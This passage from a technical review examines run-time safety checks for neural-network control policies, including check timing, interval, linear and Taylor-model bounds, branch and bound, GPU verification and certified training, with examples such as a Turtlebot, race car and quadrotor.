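Across all their tests, including some with other starting states, the average stayed below 16 milliseconds, less than a sixth of the control interval. For the eight-layer network, on which SEEV gave no answer, the monitor found violations of the certificate's conditions in 5 traces when it looked 40 steps ahead and in 164 when it looked 200 steps ahead. (The passing and failing traces listed for this network at 200 steps add up to 306, not 323, so at least one of the counts may be wrong.)

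The theorem requires every check to finish within ε seconds, so a single overrun breaks its condition. Henzinger and colleagues report only average times. An average of 16 milliseconds is well within a 100-millisecond interval, but it doesn't show whether any check overran.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* shows how much longer the slowest checks can take than the average. Each check on a one-tenth-scale race car had 25 milliseconds to finish. The checks took 9 to 15 milliseconds on average, depending on the computer and the speed, but the longest check in a one-minute run typically took 24 to 32 milliseconds. In the worst setting, 2.8% of checks missed the deadline. The car chose an action every 50 milliseconds, so a small overrun did not necessarily delay an action.

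Even these are only the longest times the researchers observed. They gave no worst-case bound because their software, built on the Robot Operating System, was too dynamic and distributed to analyse exhaustively. They also ran it on ordinary Linux instead of a real-time operating system, which would have let them set priorities and time limits for each task.

### What else must a check provide?

A fast verdict can still be wrong, or too cautious to be useful. A check has to meet six further requirements.

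| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Soundness | An unsafe policy passes and the fallback never starts |
| Bounded worst-case time and memory | The check stalls or runs out of memory in the hardest situations |
| A useful rate of positive verdicts | The fallback is in control most of the time |
| Acceptance of specifications not seen in training | Engineers must train or build something new before they can check a new rule |
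| An explicit "cannot decide" | Operators cannot tell a real violation from a loose bound or a timeout |
| A model that matches the real system | The proof is about a system that behaves differently |

**Soundness** has to hold for the program as well as for the mathematics. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) notes that earlier work on run-time reachability trusted the program that computed the reachable sets. It instead uses the VeriPhy toolchain, which proves the monitor correct and preserves the proof down to the machine code. Stopping a check early can also make it unsound, because the untested part of the reachable set may contain a violation. The race car's program therefore always finishes its current pass before giving a verdict, which is why it sometimes misses its deadline.

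Memory can be a tighter limit than time on small devices. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor. On a microcontroller, the policies' running time varied by less than 25 nanoseconds, and the chip was idle more than 97% of the time. A check on such a chip would have plenty of processor time but might have very little memory. The satellite monitor, for example, must store a record of the cubes it has verified, and this record grows with the search.

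A check that always returned "unsafe" would be sound, so soundness alone isn't enough. On a race car whose exact position was available, the learned controller drove about 80% of the time when the check assumed exact values for the car's parameters, but only 38% when it allowed for 45% uncertainty in them. When the car had to estimate its position from its sensors, the share fell from 77% to less than 2%.

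**New specifications** are a problem for a monitor that relies on a trained certificate B. The satellite monitor takes the unsafe set as an input, so an engineer could add a new obstacle to that set. If the cone misses the obstacle, the system is safe for the whole horizon, regardless of B. But if the cone touches the obstacle, the binary search works only if B is negative there, and a certificate built for the old rule may not be. When the position limit for the point on the line dropped from 1.5 to 1.3, B stayed positive at 1.4, so the search would find no zero between 1.0 and 1.4. The monitor would first need to test whether B is negative throughout the new unsafe region and, if it is not, report that the certificate no longer applies.

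Its only verdicts are 1 and 0, so it cannot report that it is unable to decide. A 0 means that the certificate fails somewhere in the predicted region, which is larger than the part the system will visit. The verdict then stays at 0 for the rest of the run, even if the system never goes near the place where the certificate fails. If there were a separate "cannot decide" verdict, the system could try a tighter calculation when it had time, and operators would not mistake a loose bound for evidence of a bad policy.

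**The model** can fail even when every calculation is right. The race car's check predicts where the car would go if it held its present steering and throttle for a second, although the controller chooses again every 50 milliseconds. It also assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction, so it can miss a collision caused by a car that swerves. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) addresses such failures by testing during operation whether the physical system still behaves as its model allows, with margins for sensor error and actuator disturbances. When the test fails, the proof no longer applies and the fallback has to take over.

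### Which requirements conflict?

If a check is unfinished at its deadline, the program can report "safe", which may be unsound, or continue and be late. Reporting "cannot decide" avoids both errors, but every such report lowers the rate of positive verdicts. Faster algorithms don't necessarily solve this problem, since many are faster because they use looser bounds, which leave more cases undecided.

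A realistic model also makes positive verdicts rarer. The race car's check gave the most "safe" verdicts when it assumed exact parameters, but those verdicts were also the most likely to be wrong if the model had a small error. Engineers therefore can't judge a check by its rate of positive verdicts without knowing how much uncertainty it allows for.

A slow check needs a longer horizon, which slows the check further. Suppose a monitor has no access to the policy and can assume only that a vehicle's acceleration lies between −5 and 5 metres per second squared. After t seconds, the vehicle may be up to 2.5t² metres ahead of or behind where it would have been at constant speed. With h = 2 and ε = 0.1, each check must cover 2.2 seconds, and the error can reach 12 metres either way. With ε = 0.5, it must cover 3 seconds, and the error can reach 22.5 metres. A larger region of possible positions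 is more likely to touch an obstacle, so there are more warnings and more work for the verifier. Shortening h instead would leave too little time to stop. In the race-car experiments, a much longer horizon eliminated the remaining collisions, but the fallback controller then drove far more of the time.

Speed also conflicts with the ability to accept new rules. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* describes provably correct reachability in real time as hard, and performs the heavy computations before deployment. The run-time check then only has to test simple conditions, but these guarantee only the properties that engineers proved in advance. A verifier that accepts any new obstacle has to do more of its computation after the obstacle appears.

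Operators can ease several of these conflicts by slowing the system down. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* turns the protective distance into a speed limit for the robot, and operators can do the same for the vehicle. If detection, checking and switching take a full second, a 14-metre warning is still enough at speeds up to about 7.8 metres per second.

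## Which verification algorithms are fast enough, and what do they give up?

An exact verifier for a neural network either proves a property or finds an input that breaks it, but in the worst case each extra neuron doubles its running time. Faster verifiers compute bounds instead and leave some safe systems undecided. The number left undecided depends on what information each method discards.

### Exact verification

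*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines a verification query by a set X of inputs to consider and a set Y of outputs that would break the property. The verifier checks whether any input in X leads to an output in Y. If none does, it has proved the property.

Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on or off. For a fixed on/off pattern, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can quickly find a violation or rule one out. But a network of n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns.

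One way to search these patterns is to turn the query into a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Its output y equals ReLU(z) exactly when some δ, equal to 0 or 1, satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal z, so the neuron is on. If δ is 0, the first and third force y to be 0. A general-purpose solver can search over the values of δ.

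*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) treats the query as a satisfiability problem instead. Its algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. It lets variables break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and guesses whether a neuron is on or off only when repairs are not enough. Earlier dedicated tools could handle about 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. Reluplex proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For example, it proved that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

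Katz and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a linear program can quickly confirm a violation, given which ReLUs are on and which are off. It is as hard as any other problem in NP because ReLU networks can encode logic. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "a or b or c". This encoding fails for fractional inputs, but the query can rule them out by requiring a − ReLU(2a − 1) to be zero, which for a between 0 and 1 is true only at the two ends. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

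NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Many real queries are much easier, but they can still take far too long for use at run time. Elsaleh and colleagues used the exact verifier Marabou to find how far an image of a handwritten digit could change before a network classified it differently. Each image required several queries and took 316 seconds on average, and Marabou finished only 160 of 1,000 images before the timeout.

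A closed loop is even harder to verify exactly, because checking ten steps requires ten copies of the policy. The Turtlebot's policy has 128 hidden neurons, so the check would involve 1,280, along with the sines and cosines in the robot's equations of motion. Exact reachability is undecidable for nonlinear systems in general (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, *POLAR-Express*), so no algorithm can answer every case.

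### Interval bounds

The fastest alternative is interval bound propagation, which stores only a lower and an upper bound on each quantity. For a weighted sum, the verifier picks the end of each input interval that makes the sum smallest, then the end that makes it largest. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends. This takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

Intervals don't record how quantities depend on each other. If the point on the line starts in [0.8, 1.2] and the policy is u = −0.5x, the action lies in [−0.6, −0.4]. Interval arithmetic then puts the next position, x + u, in [0.2, 0.8]. Reaching 0.2 would require x = 0.8 and u = −0.6, but the policy outputs −0.6 only when x = 1.2.

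The next step repeats the error on a wider interval. For positions in [0.2, 0.8], the action lies in [−0.4, −0.1], so the next position bound is [−0.2, 0.7]. The bound's width grows by 50% at each step, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.9, while the true width halves, from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1.

Even this crude interval method may be enough if the starting set is small. With the wall at 0.35, interval bounds can't show that the first step from [0.8, 1.2] is safe, although the true next set, [0.4, 0.6], misses the wall. But if the sensors place the point in [0.88, 0.92], the interval bound for the next position is [0.42, 0.48], which is wider than the true set, [0.44, 0.46], but still misses the wall.

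Intervals can also prove the earlier rule that x must stay below 0.55 from step 1 on, but only through step 8. Starting from [0.88, 0.92], the upper bound is 0.52 at step 8 and 0.77 at step 9. A verifier that restarts from a new measurement every few steps would do so before the bound became too loose to prove the rule.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each quantity depends on the starting state. CROWN, a widely used version, works in four stages:

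1. It finds the range of values that can enter each neuron.
2. If that range includes zero, it replaces the ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never below the function on this range and one that is never above it. Otherwise the neuron is always on or always off and needs no approximation.
3. It works backwards from the output, substituting one layer into the next, until the output lies between two linear functions of the input.
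4. It evaluates these functions at the corners of the starting set where they are lowest and highest.

This takes more computation than intervals because the verifier multiplies matrices by matrices, while an ordinary run of the network multiplies a matrix by a vector. The result is exact for the point on the line because the verifier keeps u as −0.5x. The sum x + u then becomes 0.5x, and the bounds are [0.4, 0.6] and then [0.2, 0.3].

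Most learned policies aren't linear, and the bounds on them are usually somewhat loose. Katz and colleagues give the example of a network with two hidden neurons whose output always equals its input, which can be built as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Multiplying the output by −0.5 gives a network that computes exactly the policy u = −0.5x. For x in [0.8, 1.2], the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so linear bounds are still exact.

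Now suppose that the point may start anywhere in [−1, 1]. Either neuron may be on or off, so the verifier has to use lines:

- ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5.
- ReLU(−x) lies between −0.5x and −0.5x + 0.5.

Combining them puts the action between −0.5x − 0.25 and −0.5x + 0.25. The next position is then between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25, so it lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. The true range is [−0.5, 0.5], and interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 1.5].

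The upper lines are the tightest possible, and the mixed-integer conditions give the same lines if δ may take any value between 0 and 1. A lower line through the origin may have any slope from 0 to 1. In this example, a slope of 1 for each neuron would give the exact range, but no single slope is best for every network, and searching for good slopes takes time.

### Taylor models

A straight line fits a ReLU poorly near zero, where the function bends. A Taylor model bounds a function by a polynomial plus an interval for the error. POLAR-Express, the tool used in the Turtlebot experiment, computes one for the policy layer by layer. When a ReLU's input range includes zero, it uses a Bernstein polynomial p, which blends the ReLU's values at evenly spaced points. Wang and colleagues prove that p is never below the ReLU and that the gap between them is widest at zero, where it equals p(0). If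 the tool shifts p down by p(0)/2, the error is at most p(0)/2 in either direction.

On [−1, 1], the degree-1 polynomial is the line (z + 1)/2, with a gap of 0.5 at zero. The degree-2 polynomial is the parabola (z + 1)²/4, with a gap of 0.25. With parabolas for both neurons of the example policy, the squared terms cancel, and the next position is 0.5x with an error of at most 0.125. The next position therefore lies in [−0.625, 0.625], compared with [−0.75, 0.75] for the parallel lines.

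The tool must then carry the bound through the equations of motion, which give rates of change. The usual procedure appears in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026). The tool starts with a rough polynomial for the path, substitutes it into the equations and integrates to get a better one, then repeats. To bound the remaining error, it picks a trial interval and integrates once more. The bound is valid if the new error lies inside that interval; otherwise, the tool enlarges the interval and repeats the check. Because time is one of the polynomial's variables, the bound also covers the motion between control steps.

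How a tool connects the policy to the equations of motion can matter more than how tightly it bounds the policy alone. Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with a combination of α,β-CROWN, an extended version of CROWN, and Flow\*, a reachability tool for equations of motion. In the combination, α,β-CROWN passes Flow\* only a range of actions, which introduces the same error as treating x and u as independent. On a cruise-control task with six state variables and 50 control steps, the combination gave no conclusive result after 1,806 seconds. POLAR-Express, which keeps the polynomials throughout, proved the property in 2.8 seconds.

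The number of terms in a polynomial grows rapidly with the number of variables and the degree. On a six-core processor, POLAR-Express took between 0.03 seconds for a system with two variables and almost nine minutes for a quadrotor with twelve. None of the other six tools in the comparison verified the quadrotor. CORA, one of the six, returned sets that didn't contain all the simulated runs, so it wasn't sound in that case.

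### Splitting a query

When a bound is too loose to decide a query, the verifier can split the query and bound each part separately. It can divide the starting set, or assume that a neuron is on in one part and off in the other. This procedure, called branch and bound, drops a part once its bounds rule out a violation, splits any part that is still undecided, and stops if it finds a real violation.

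For the ReLU policy on [−1, 1], one split at zero is enough to find the exact range of the next position. If x is positive, the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the next position is 0.5x and lies in [0, 0.5]. If x is negative, the first neuron is off and the second is on, and the range is [−0.5, 0]. The full range is therefore [−0.5, 0.5].

For a ReLU network, branch and bound is complete, because after enough splits every neuron is fixed and no approximation remains. In the worst case it examines all 2ⁿ patterns, as in exact verification. A run-time verifier can instead stop at its deadline and report the result as undecided.

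Splitting the starting set into a few parts can help a lot, especially if a graphics processor (GPU) handles the parts in parallel. In one test by Shen and Chou, using eight parts reduced the volume of the reachable set from 91.9 to 27.6 and increased the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

Splitting helps less when many variables contribute to the slack. For a simulated arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, Shen and Chou bounded the position of the arm's tip over 100 steps:

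| Method | Width in x | Width in y | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part | 0.84 | 1.23 | 53 ms |
| 64 parts | 0.81 | 0.98 | 119 ms |
| 512 parts | 0.74 | 0.90 | 385 ms |
| 100,000 sampled runs | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1,094 ms |

The sampled runs cover only part of the true set, so the set's width lies between that of the sampled runs and that of the bounds. With 512 parts, a verifier can halve only nine of the 40 variables once each, and halving all 40 would take about a trillion parts.

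### How errors build up over time

A small difference in one step can grow large over many steps. In the table below, the ReLU policy starts in [−1, 1], and the bound is converted to an interval after every step.

| Method | Bound after one step | Bound after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | ±1.5 | ±58 |
| Parallel lines | ±0.75 | ±0.056 |
| Parabolas | ±0.625 | ±0.009 |
| Lines with a split at zero | ±0.5 | ±0.001 |

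The last row is exact. The bound from parallel lines is 1.5 times as wide as the true range after one step and about 58 times (1.5¹⁰) as wide after ten. It still proves that the point never leaves [−1, 1], because the first bound already lies inside that interval. If this is the only rule to prove, the parabolas and the split are unnecessary.

With more than one variable, converting the bound to a box at each step adds another error, called the wrapping effect. Suppose a system has two state variables, rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, and starts in a square that extends from −1 to 1 in both directions. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it extends from −1.41 to 1.41. If the verifier starts the next step from this box, the box after that extends from −2 to 2, even though the true set has turned by 90 degrees and is the original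 square again. After a full turn, the bound is 16 times too wide.

A verifier can avoid it by combining the two steps into a single 90-degree rotation before drawing any box. POLAR-Express does something similar inside the network by storing each error interval with the matrices that later layers apply to it and computing a box only at the end. The computation needed for this tracking grows with the square of the number of layers.

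Chaudhury and colleagues describe the same choice for the closed loop, between bounding one step at a time and joining several copies of the loop to bound them all at once. The joint calculation is tighter because it keeps the connections between variables from one step to the next. But to bound step 10 it must go back through ten copies, so bounding all of the first ten steps takes roughly 55 passes instead of 10. Chaudhury and colleagues bound one step at a time and train their policies so that the looser bounds are enough.

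Shen and Chou compared the joint calculation with their step-by-step tool on a randomly initialised network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons, over ten steps from 128 starting sets. The joint calculation gave slightly tighter bounds, but the step-by-step tool was about 100 times faster. The comparison doesn't show how much of that speedup came from the shorter calculation and how much from their more efficient software.

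Even good bounds can fail over long horizons. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon to five times its usual length for a neural quadrotor controller in continuous time, the bounds became infinite in 42% of runs. Splitting the starting set along the roll, pitch and yaw variables reduced this to 24%. Interval methods had trouble much sooner. The interval tool immrax returned infinite bounds in up to 95% of cases on a quadrotor over just ten steps.

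### The Turtlebot's time limit

For the Turtlebot, Yang and colleagues needed each check to finish within 0.2 seconds on an Intel i7 computer that also ran the simulation. By default, POLAR-Express looked ten steps ahead, using Taylor models and Bernstein polynomials of degree 2. With these settings, the robot made its left turn around one obstacle and then around several, switching to the avoidance routine and back as needed.

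Only Taylor models of degree 3 or lower met the time limit on average. The degree of the Bernstein polynomials had little effect on the time. Checking further ahead took longer, and a 15-step check, at 0.26 seconds, was too slow to run in every cycle.

A longer horizon also made the robot more cautious. Extending it from ten steps to 30 increased the avoidance routine's time in control from 21 seconds to 29, or from 27% of the trip to 32%, and lengthened the trip from 78 seconds to about 89. Yang and colleagues attribute the extra caution partly to obstacles that the longer check found earlier and partly to the slack that built up in its bounds.

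The experiment shows that, under favourable conditions, a general verification tool can keep up with a small neural policy on ordinary hardware. The robot's top speed is 0.22 metres per second, so it moves at most 4.4 centimetres between checks. The reported times are only averages. Yang and colleagues also assume, without proof, that the avoidance routine is safe.

### Faster checks on GPUs

GPUs are well suited to linear bounds because most of the work is matrix multiplication. Full Taylor models are harder to run on GPUs because the number of polynomial terms varies between calculations. Shen and Chou therefore keep only linear terms and, where needed, products of a linear term with time, so every calculation has the same size. They also make CROWN use parallel lines as bounds, so its output fits directly into the Taylor model and preserves the link between state and action.

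This tool took 0.14 seconds to bound 100 steps of a single simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, and 0.20 seconds for six quadrotors flying as a coupled swarm with 72 variables in total. The bounds covered two seconds of flight, and the position bounds averaged 1.37 times the width of the sampled runs. POLAR-Express needed nine minutes for a quadrotor in 2023, but on a different task, so the two times aren't directly comparable. The newer result does show that having 72 variables no longer rules out checking a system during operation.

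*GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) reports control rates of up to 67 updates per second and systems with up to 168 states, including some with neural-network dynamics. These two maximums may come from different systems. The method plans robust motions with guaranteed error bounds rather than checking a fixed policy, but both tasks depend on fast over-approximation.

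A robot's own computer is usually slower than the RTX 4090 desktop card on which Shen and Chou ran their tests. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) timed a solver that computes value functions on a grid, using both a desktop-class GPU and a Jetson AGX Thor, an embedded computer for robots. The Thor was about 2.4 to 3.5 times slower, but it still solved a three-variable problem in 15 milliseconds with 41 grid points per variable, and in 355 milliseconds with 101. These times are well below the seconds to minutes that Derajić gave for grid solutions, so a new value function for a small system may now be quick enough to compute during operation.

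A value function describes the best possible control, so these times don't directly measure how long it takes to check a learned policy. If bound propagation slowed by a similar factor on the Thor, a 5-millisecond check would take up to about 17 milliseconds, still a small part of the 400-millisecond budget in the braking example.

### Reusing earlier proofs

A verifier can save time by reusing parts of an earlier proof, such as stored reachable sets. A verifier that encodes the unsafe region in the query itself has no stored reachable sets, but its search still produces other facts that may be reusable.

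Elsaleh and colleagues save these facts as conflicts, which are combinations of on and off neurons that branch and bound has ruled out. For example, with the ReLU policy and a start in [0.8, 1.2], the first neuron can't be off because x is positive. The verifier stores "first neuron off" as a conflict, and a satisfiability solver uses it to skip branches in later queries.

Every old conflict provably remains valid if the network is the same and neither X nor Y has gained new points. If the sensors narrow the starting range from [0.8, 1.2] to [0.88, 0.92], the verifier can reuse all the old conflicts. If the first query had proved the property, the narrower query wouldn't need a search. Saved conflicts are therefore useful mainly after a query that timed out or found a violation.

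This condition excludes many of the changes that matter at run time. A new obstacle adds states to Y, so old conflicts may no longer hold. The verifier can keep its proof for the old obstacles and run a separate query for the new one, but that query starts without the saved conflicts. The system's own motion causes a similar problem. One step after [0.88, 0.92], the point is in [0.44, 0.46], which is outside the original starting set. To reuse conflicts from one check to the next, engineers would have to begin with a query whose starting set covers the system's whole operating region.

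The measured speedups are also modest. For the digit-recognition network, reuse reduced the average time per image from 316 to 234 seconds. In another test, Elsaleh and colleagues took 491 queries from the training of a certificate for a simulated spacecraft with four state variables. Whenever a query timed out, the verifier split the input set, and the smaller queries reused its conflicts. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, which is still far too slow for a check during docking.

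*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) reuses proof work across different specifications for one network. Its examples include image changes such as patches and geometric transformations, where a verifier must prove the same kind of property for many related sets of inputs.

When engineers retrain a policy, conflicts found for the old network may not hold for the new one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) instead reuses the way an earlier proof split the problem. The verifier starts from a modified version of the old branch-and-bound tree and favours the kinds of split that worked well before. It still has to compute new bounds for every subproblem, since the old bounds were computed from the old weights. It saves time by not having to work out again where to split, so the saving should be largest when retraining has changed the network only slightly.

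## Can a policy be trained so that a fast verifier is enough?

Whether a fast verifier can prove a rule depends on the policy's network as well as on the verifier. When the policy for the point on the line was the network −0.5(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), linear bounds from a start in [−1, 1] gave [−0.75, 0.75] instead of the exact [−0.5, 0.5]. The network 0.5 − 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) chooses the same action everywhere in [−1, 1], but its single neuron is always on there, so linear bounds are exact. Both networks would satisfy a new rule requiring the point to stay within [−0.6, 0.6] from step 1 on, but the verifier could prove this only for the second.

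Engineers can rarely rewrite a network by hand like this. Chaudhury and colleagues instead run the fast verifier during training and adjust the weights until its bounds are tight.

### Verification inside the training loop

This approach, called certified training, comes from image classification. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how a verifier uses interval bounds to compute a lower bound on the gap between the correct label's score and every other score, for all images within a small distance of the original. If the lower bound is positive, all of those images get the correct label, so training tries to raise the bound. Researchers have also trained networks to keep more neurons always on or always off, because an exact verifier then has fewer on-off patterns to search.

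A policy needs bounds over many steps. One earlier method estimated numerically how the weights affected these bounds, by changing the weights slightly and running the verifier again. Chaudhury's group calculates the effect directly, since CROWN's bounds come from operations that software can differentiate. Each round of training has five stages:

1. Take the box of possible starting states.
2. Use CROWN to compute a box that contains every possible next state, then repeat from that box until the horizon.
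3. Compute a loss, a single number that training tries to reduce, from all the boxes.
4. Differentiate the loss through the whole chain of bounds to find how each weight affects it.
5. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

The policy learns only from these bounds, without example runs or rewards from a simulator.

The loss is a weighted sum of several terms. In the table, aᵢ and bᵢ are the lower and upper limits of a box in state variable i, g is the centre of the goal, and a′ and b′ are the limits one step later. The last column gives the values for the point on the line when the box is [0.4, 0.6], the next box is [0.2, 0.3] and the goal region is [−0.5, 0.5].

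| Term | Formula at each step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: distance from the box's centre to the goal | ‖(a + b)/2 − g‖ | 0.5 |
| Overlap: volume of the box inside a region | ∏ max(min(bᵢ, gᵢ + 0.5) − max(aᵢ, gᵢ − 0.5), 0) | 0.1 |
| Volume: size of the box | ∏ (bᵢ − aᵢ) | 0.2 |
| Invariance: movement of the limits by the next step | ‖b′ − b‖ + ‖a′ − a‖ | 0.5 |

The overlap term needs a negative weight for the goal, so that more overlap lowers the loss, and a positive weight for obstacles. The weights printed for the main unicycle experiment have the opposite signs, probably by mistake. The separate goal term is necessary because the overlap is zero until a box touches the goal, so before then it gives training no direction towards the goal.

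A low invariance term means that successive boxes nearly coincide. This makes it more likely, but doesn't guarantee, that one box will lie inside the previous one. A box that grows very slightly at each step also has a low invariance term and proves nothing.

These penalties alone generally don't guarantee anything. Training may produce a policy whose boxes slightly overlap an obstacle if this brings them closer to the goal, so engineers still have to verify the finished policy. Chaudhury and colleagues say that some policies may fail, and suggest training separate policies for different parts of the starting set.

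### What the experiments found

In the main experiment, a simulated unicycle starts near (0, 1), with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each state variable, and must reach a goal centred at (7, 7) while avoiding two obstacles. A neural policy trained with numerical gradients performed poorly and was sensitive to the starting state. Chaudhury and colleagues then trained two policies with CROWN. One was affine, meaning each action is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. Its sampled runs avoided the obstacles, but the bounds on its possible states didn't, so the verifier couldn't prove it safe. The other, a neural network with 64 hidden neurons, reached the goal in 24 steps, and its bounds missed both obstacles at every step.

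The affine policy shows that a simpler policy isn't always easier to verify. It has no ReLUs to approximate, so the slack must come from the vehicle's equations of motion, which contain sines, cosines and products, and from the conversion to a box at each step.

A second experiment, with a different start and goal, tested the volume term. It compared a policy with a volume weight of 4 to one with a weight of 0.05. Their sampled runs were almost identical, but CROWN's bounds were much tighter for the policy with the higher weight. Chaudhury's group shows this only in a plot and doesn't report the volumes, so the size of the improvement is unclear. They say that getting similarly tight bounds for the other policy would require a method that takes much more computation, such as branch and bound, but they don't measure how much more.

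For the invariance experiment, they gave that term a weight of 100 and applied it from step 22, which produced the invariant box described earlier. The goal was a square with sides of length 1, centred at (12, 0), but the box runs from about 8.4 to 13.9 in the x direction, about five and a half times the length of the goal. The proof therefore shows that the vehicle stays near the goal, but not that it stays at the goal.

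The largest test used a simplified quadrotor model with three position and three velocity variables, which leaves out the aircraft's orientation. A network with 96 hidden neurons controlled it towards a goal for 20 steps of 0.4 seconds each, and none of the bounds touched either of the two spherical obstacles. As with the unicycle, the bounds don't cover the motion between steps.

Training was also faster than with numerical gradients. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables, it took 44.52 seconds instead of 187.60. Chaudhury and colleagues report no times for checking a policy during operation, but their policies are small enough for fast checks to be plausible.

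### Do tight bounds survive a change of specification?

Chaudhury and colleagues did not change the specification after training in any of their experiments, so the case for using their method when specifications change depends on the form of the loss.

The volume term doesn't depend on the goal or the obstacles, so if training makes the boxes small, they stay small when a new obstacle appears. A small box is less likely to touch an obstacle that the true reachable set misses. It is also more likely to lie entirely inside the unsafe region when there is a real violation, which makes the violation easier to confirm.

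The other terms depend on the old specification. A policy that has learned to avoid two obstacles may drive into a third, and tight bounds would only reveal the problem sooner. The overlap term is zero once the boxes no longer overlap an obstacle, so it doesn't push the policy any further away. The policy could then violate a new rule that requires more clearance. For the quadrotor, Chaudhury's group added a penalty for any box within a distance of 1 from an obstacle, which may leave some room for stricter rules. The policy can't keep that margin everywhere, since the goal point is only 0.7 from the surface of one obstacle.

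The tightness of the bounds also depends on where the system is. The network 0.5 − 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) has exact bounds on [−1, 1] but loose ones on [−2, 0], where its neuron may be on or off. A policy trained from one starting box may therefore be hard to verify after a gust of wind or a detour takes the system somewhere else.

The volume term can also favour the wrong shape. A box 5 metres long and 1 centimetre wide has an area of 0.05 square metres, while a square with sides of 0.3 metres has an area of 0.09. The long box has the lower volume term, although it could reach obstacles several metres apart. Shen and Chou add the widths instead of multiplying them, which gives 5.01 metres for the long box and 0.6 metres for the square.

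Researchers could test this directly by training a policy, freezing it, and adding obstacles in places that training did not include. For each new obstacle that the policy actually avoids, they could record whether the fast verifier proves that the policy avoids it and how long the proof takes. Comparing policies trained with and without the volume term would show how much of the term's benefit carries over to new obstacles.

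### What does the policy give up?

A policy can get smaller bounds by responding less to the state. Suppose the point should reach 0 and follows u = −kx, with k between 0 and 1. Each step multiplies the position by 1 − k, so a larger k brings the point to the goal sooner and shrinks the true reachable set faster. But interval arithmetic treats x and u as independent, so its bound widens by a factor of 1 + k at each step. The bound grows unless k is 0, in which case the point never moves.

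Suppose the point starts in [0.8, 1.2] and the loss covers two steps. The goal term has a weight of 1 and the width of the interval bound has a weight of λ:

loss = (1 − k) + (1 − k)² + 0.4λ[(1 + k) + (1 + k)²]

When λ is 0.5 or less, the best k is 1, which takes the point to the goal in one step. When λ is 1, the best k is about 0.64, and a point that starts at 1.0 is at 0.13 after two steps. When λ is 2, the best k is 0.17, and the same point is at 0.69 after two steps. When λ is 2.5 or more, the best policy is to stay still.

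The crude verifier causes this trade-off. Linear bounds are exact for this policy, so their width shrinks by a factor of 1 − k, and the best k is 1 for any weight. For a neural policy in a nonlinear system, linear bounds are somewhat loose, so some of the trade-off may return. The two unicycle policies with volume weights of 4 and 0.05 behaved almost identically, which suggests that the trade-off was small in that case.

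Penalising the range of actions instead of the range of states can make a policy sluggish even when the bounds are exact. If the point's position is uncertain by 0.4, the action −kx is uncertain by 0.4k, so the penalty always pushes k down. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of such a penalty. Its policy learns from rewards, as usual in reinforcement learning, but the method also bounds the actions that the policy could take in each state given all possible sensor errors, and penalises a wide range.

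With this training, a simulated quadrotor that could move only up and down flew more slowly and so reached its goal later, but its policy was the most robust when the errors were large. A version that also penalised uncertainty in the predicted reward recovered some of the lost performance when the errors were small.

On a navigation task, the same training made verification much faster:

| Verification tool | Standard policy | Policy trained with sets |
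|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2.0 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 4.5 s |
| NNV | Not verified | 1,903 s |

The training used CORA's set calculations, but all four tools could verify the resulting policy. Engineers might therefore be able to change verifiers without retraining, although the benefit varied greatly between tools. Even the fastest check took two seconds, longer than the 0.4-second limit in the braking example.

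Wendl and colleagues also trained policies against deliberately chosen bad observations, a common way to make policies robust. These policies resisted the kind of attack used in training, but a verifier could guarantee no better performance for them than for policies trained the standard way.

*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, October 2026) shows that tightening the verifier's bounds can require almost no sacrifice at first but a large one later. The network is the difference of two parts, neither of which ever decreases when an input increases. To get an upper bound on the output, the verifier evaluates the first part at the top corner of the input box and the second at the bottom corner. For the lower bound, it swaps the corners. Computing both bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice. In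 one test with an eight-layer network, this method took 0.21 milliseconds, compared with 53.8 for CROWN.

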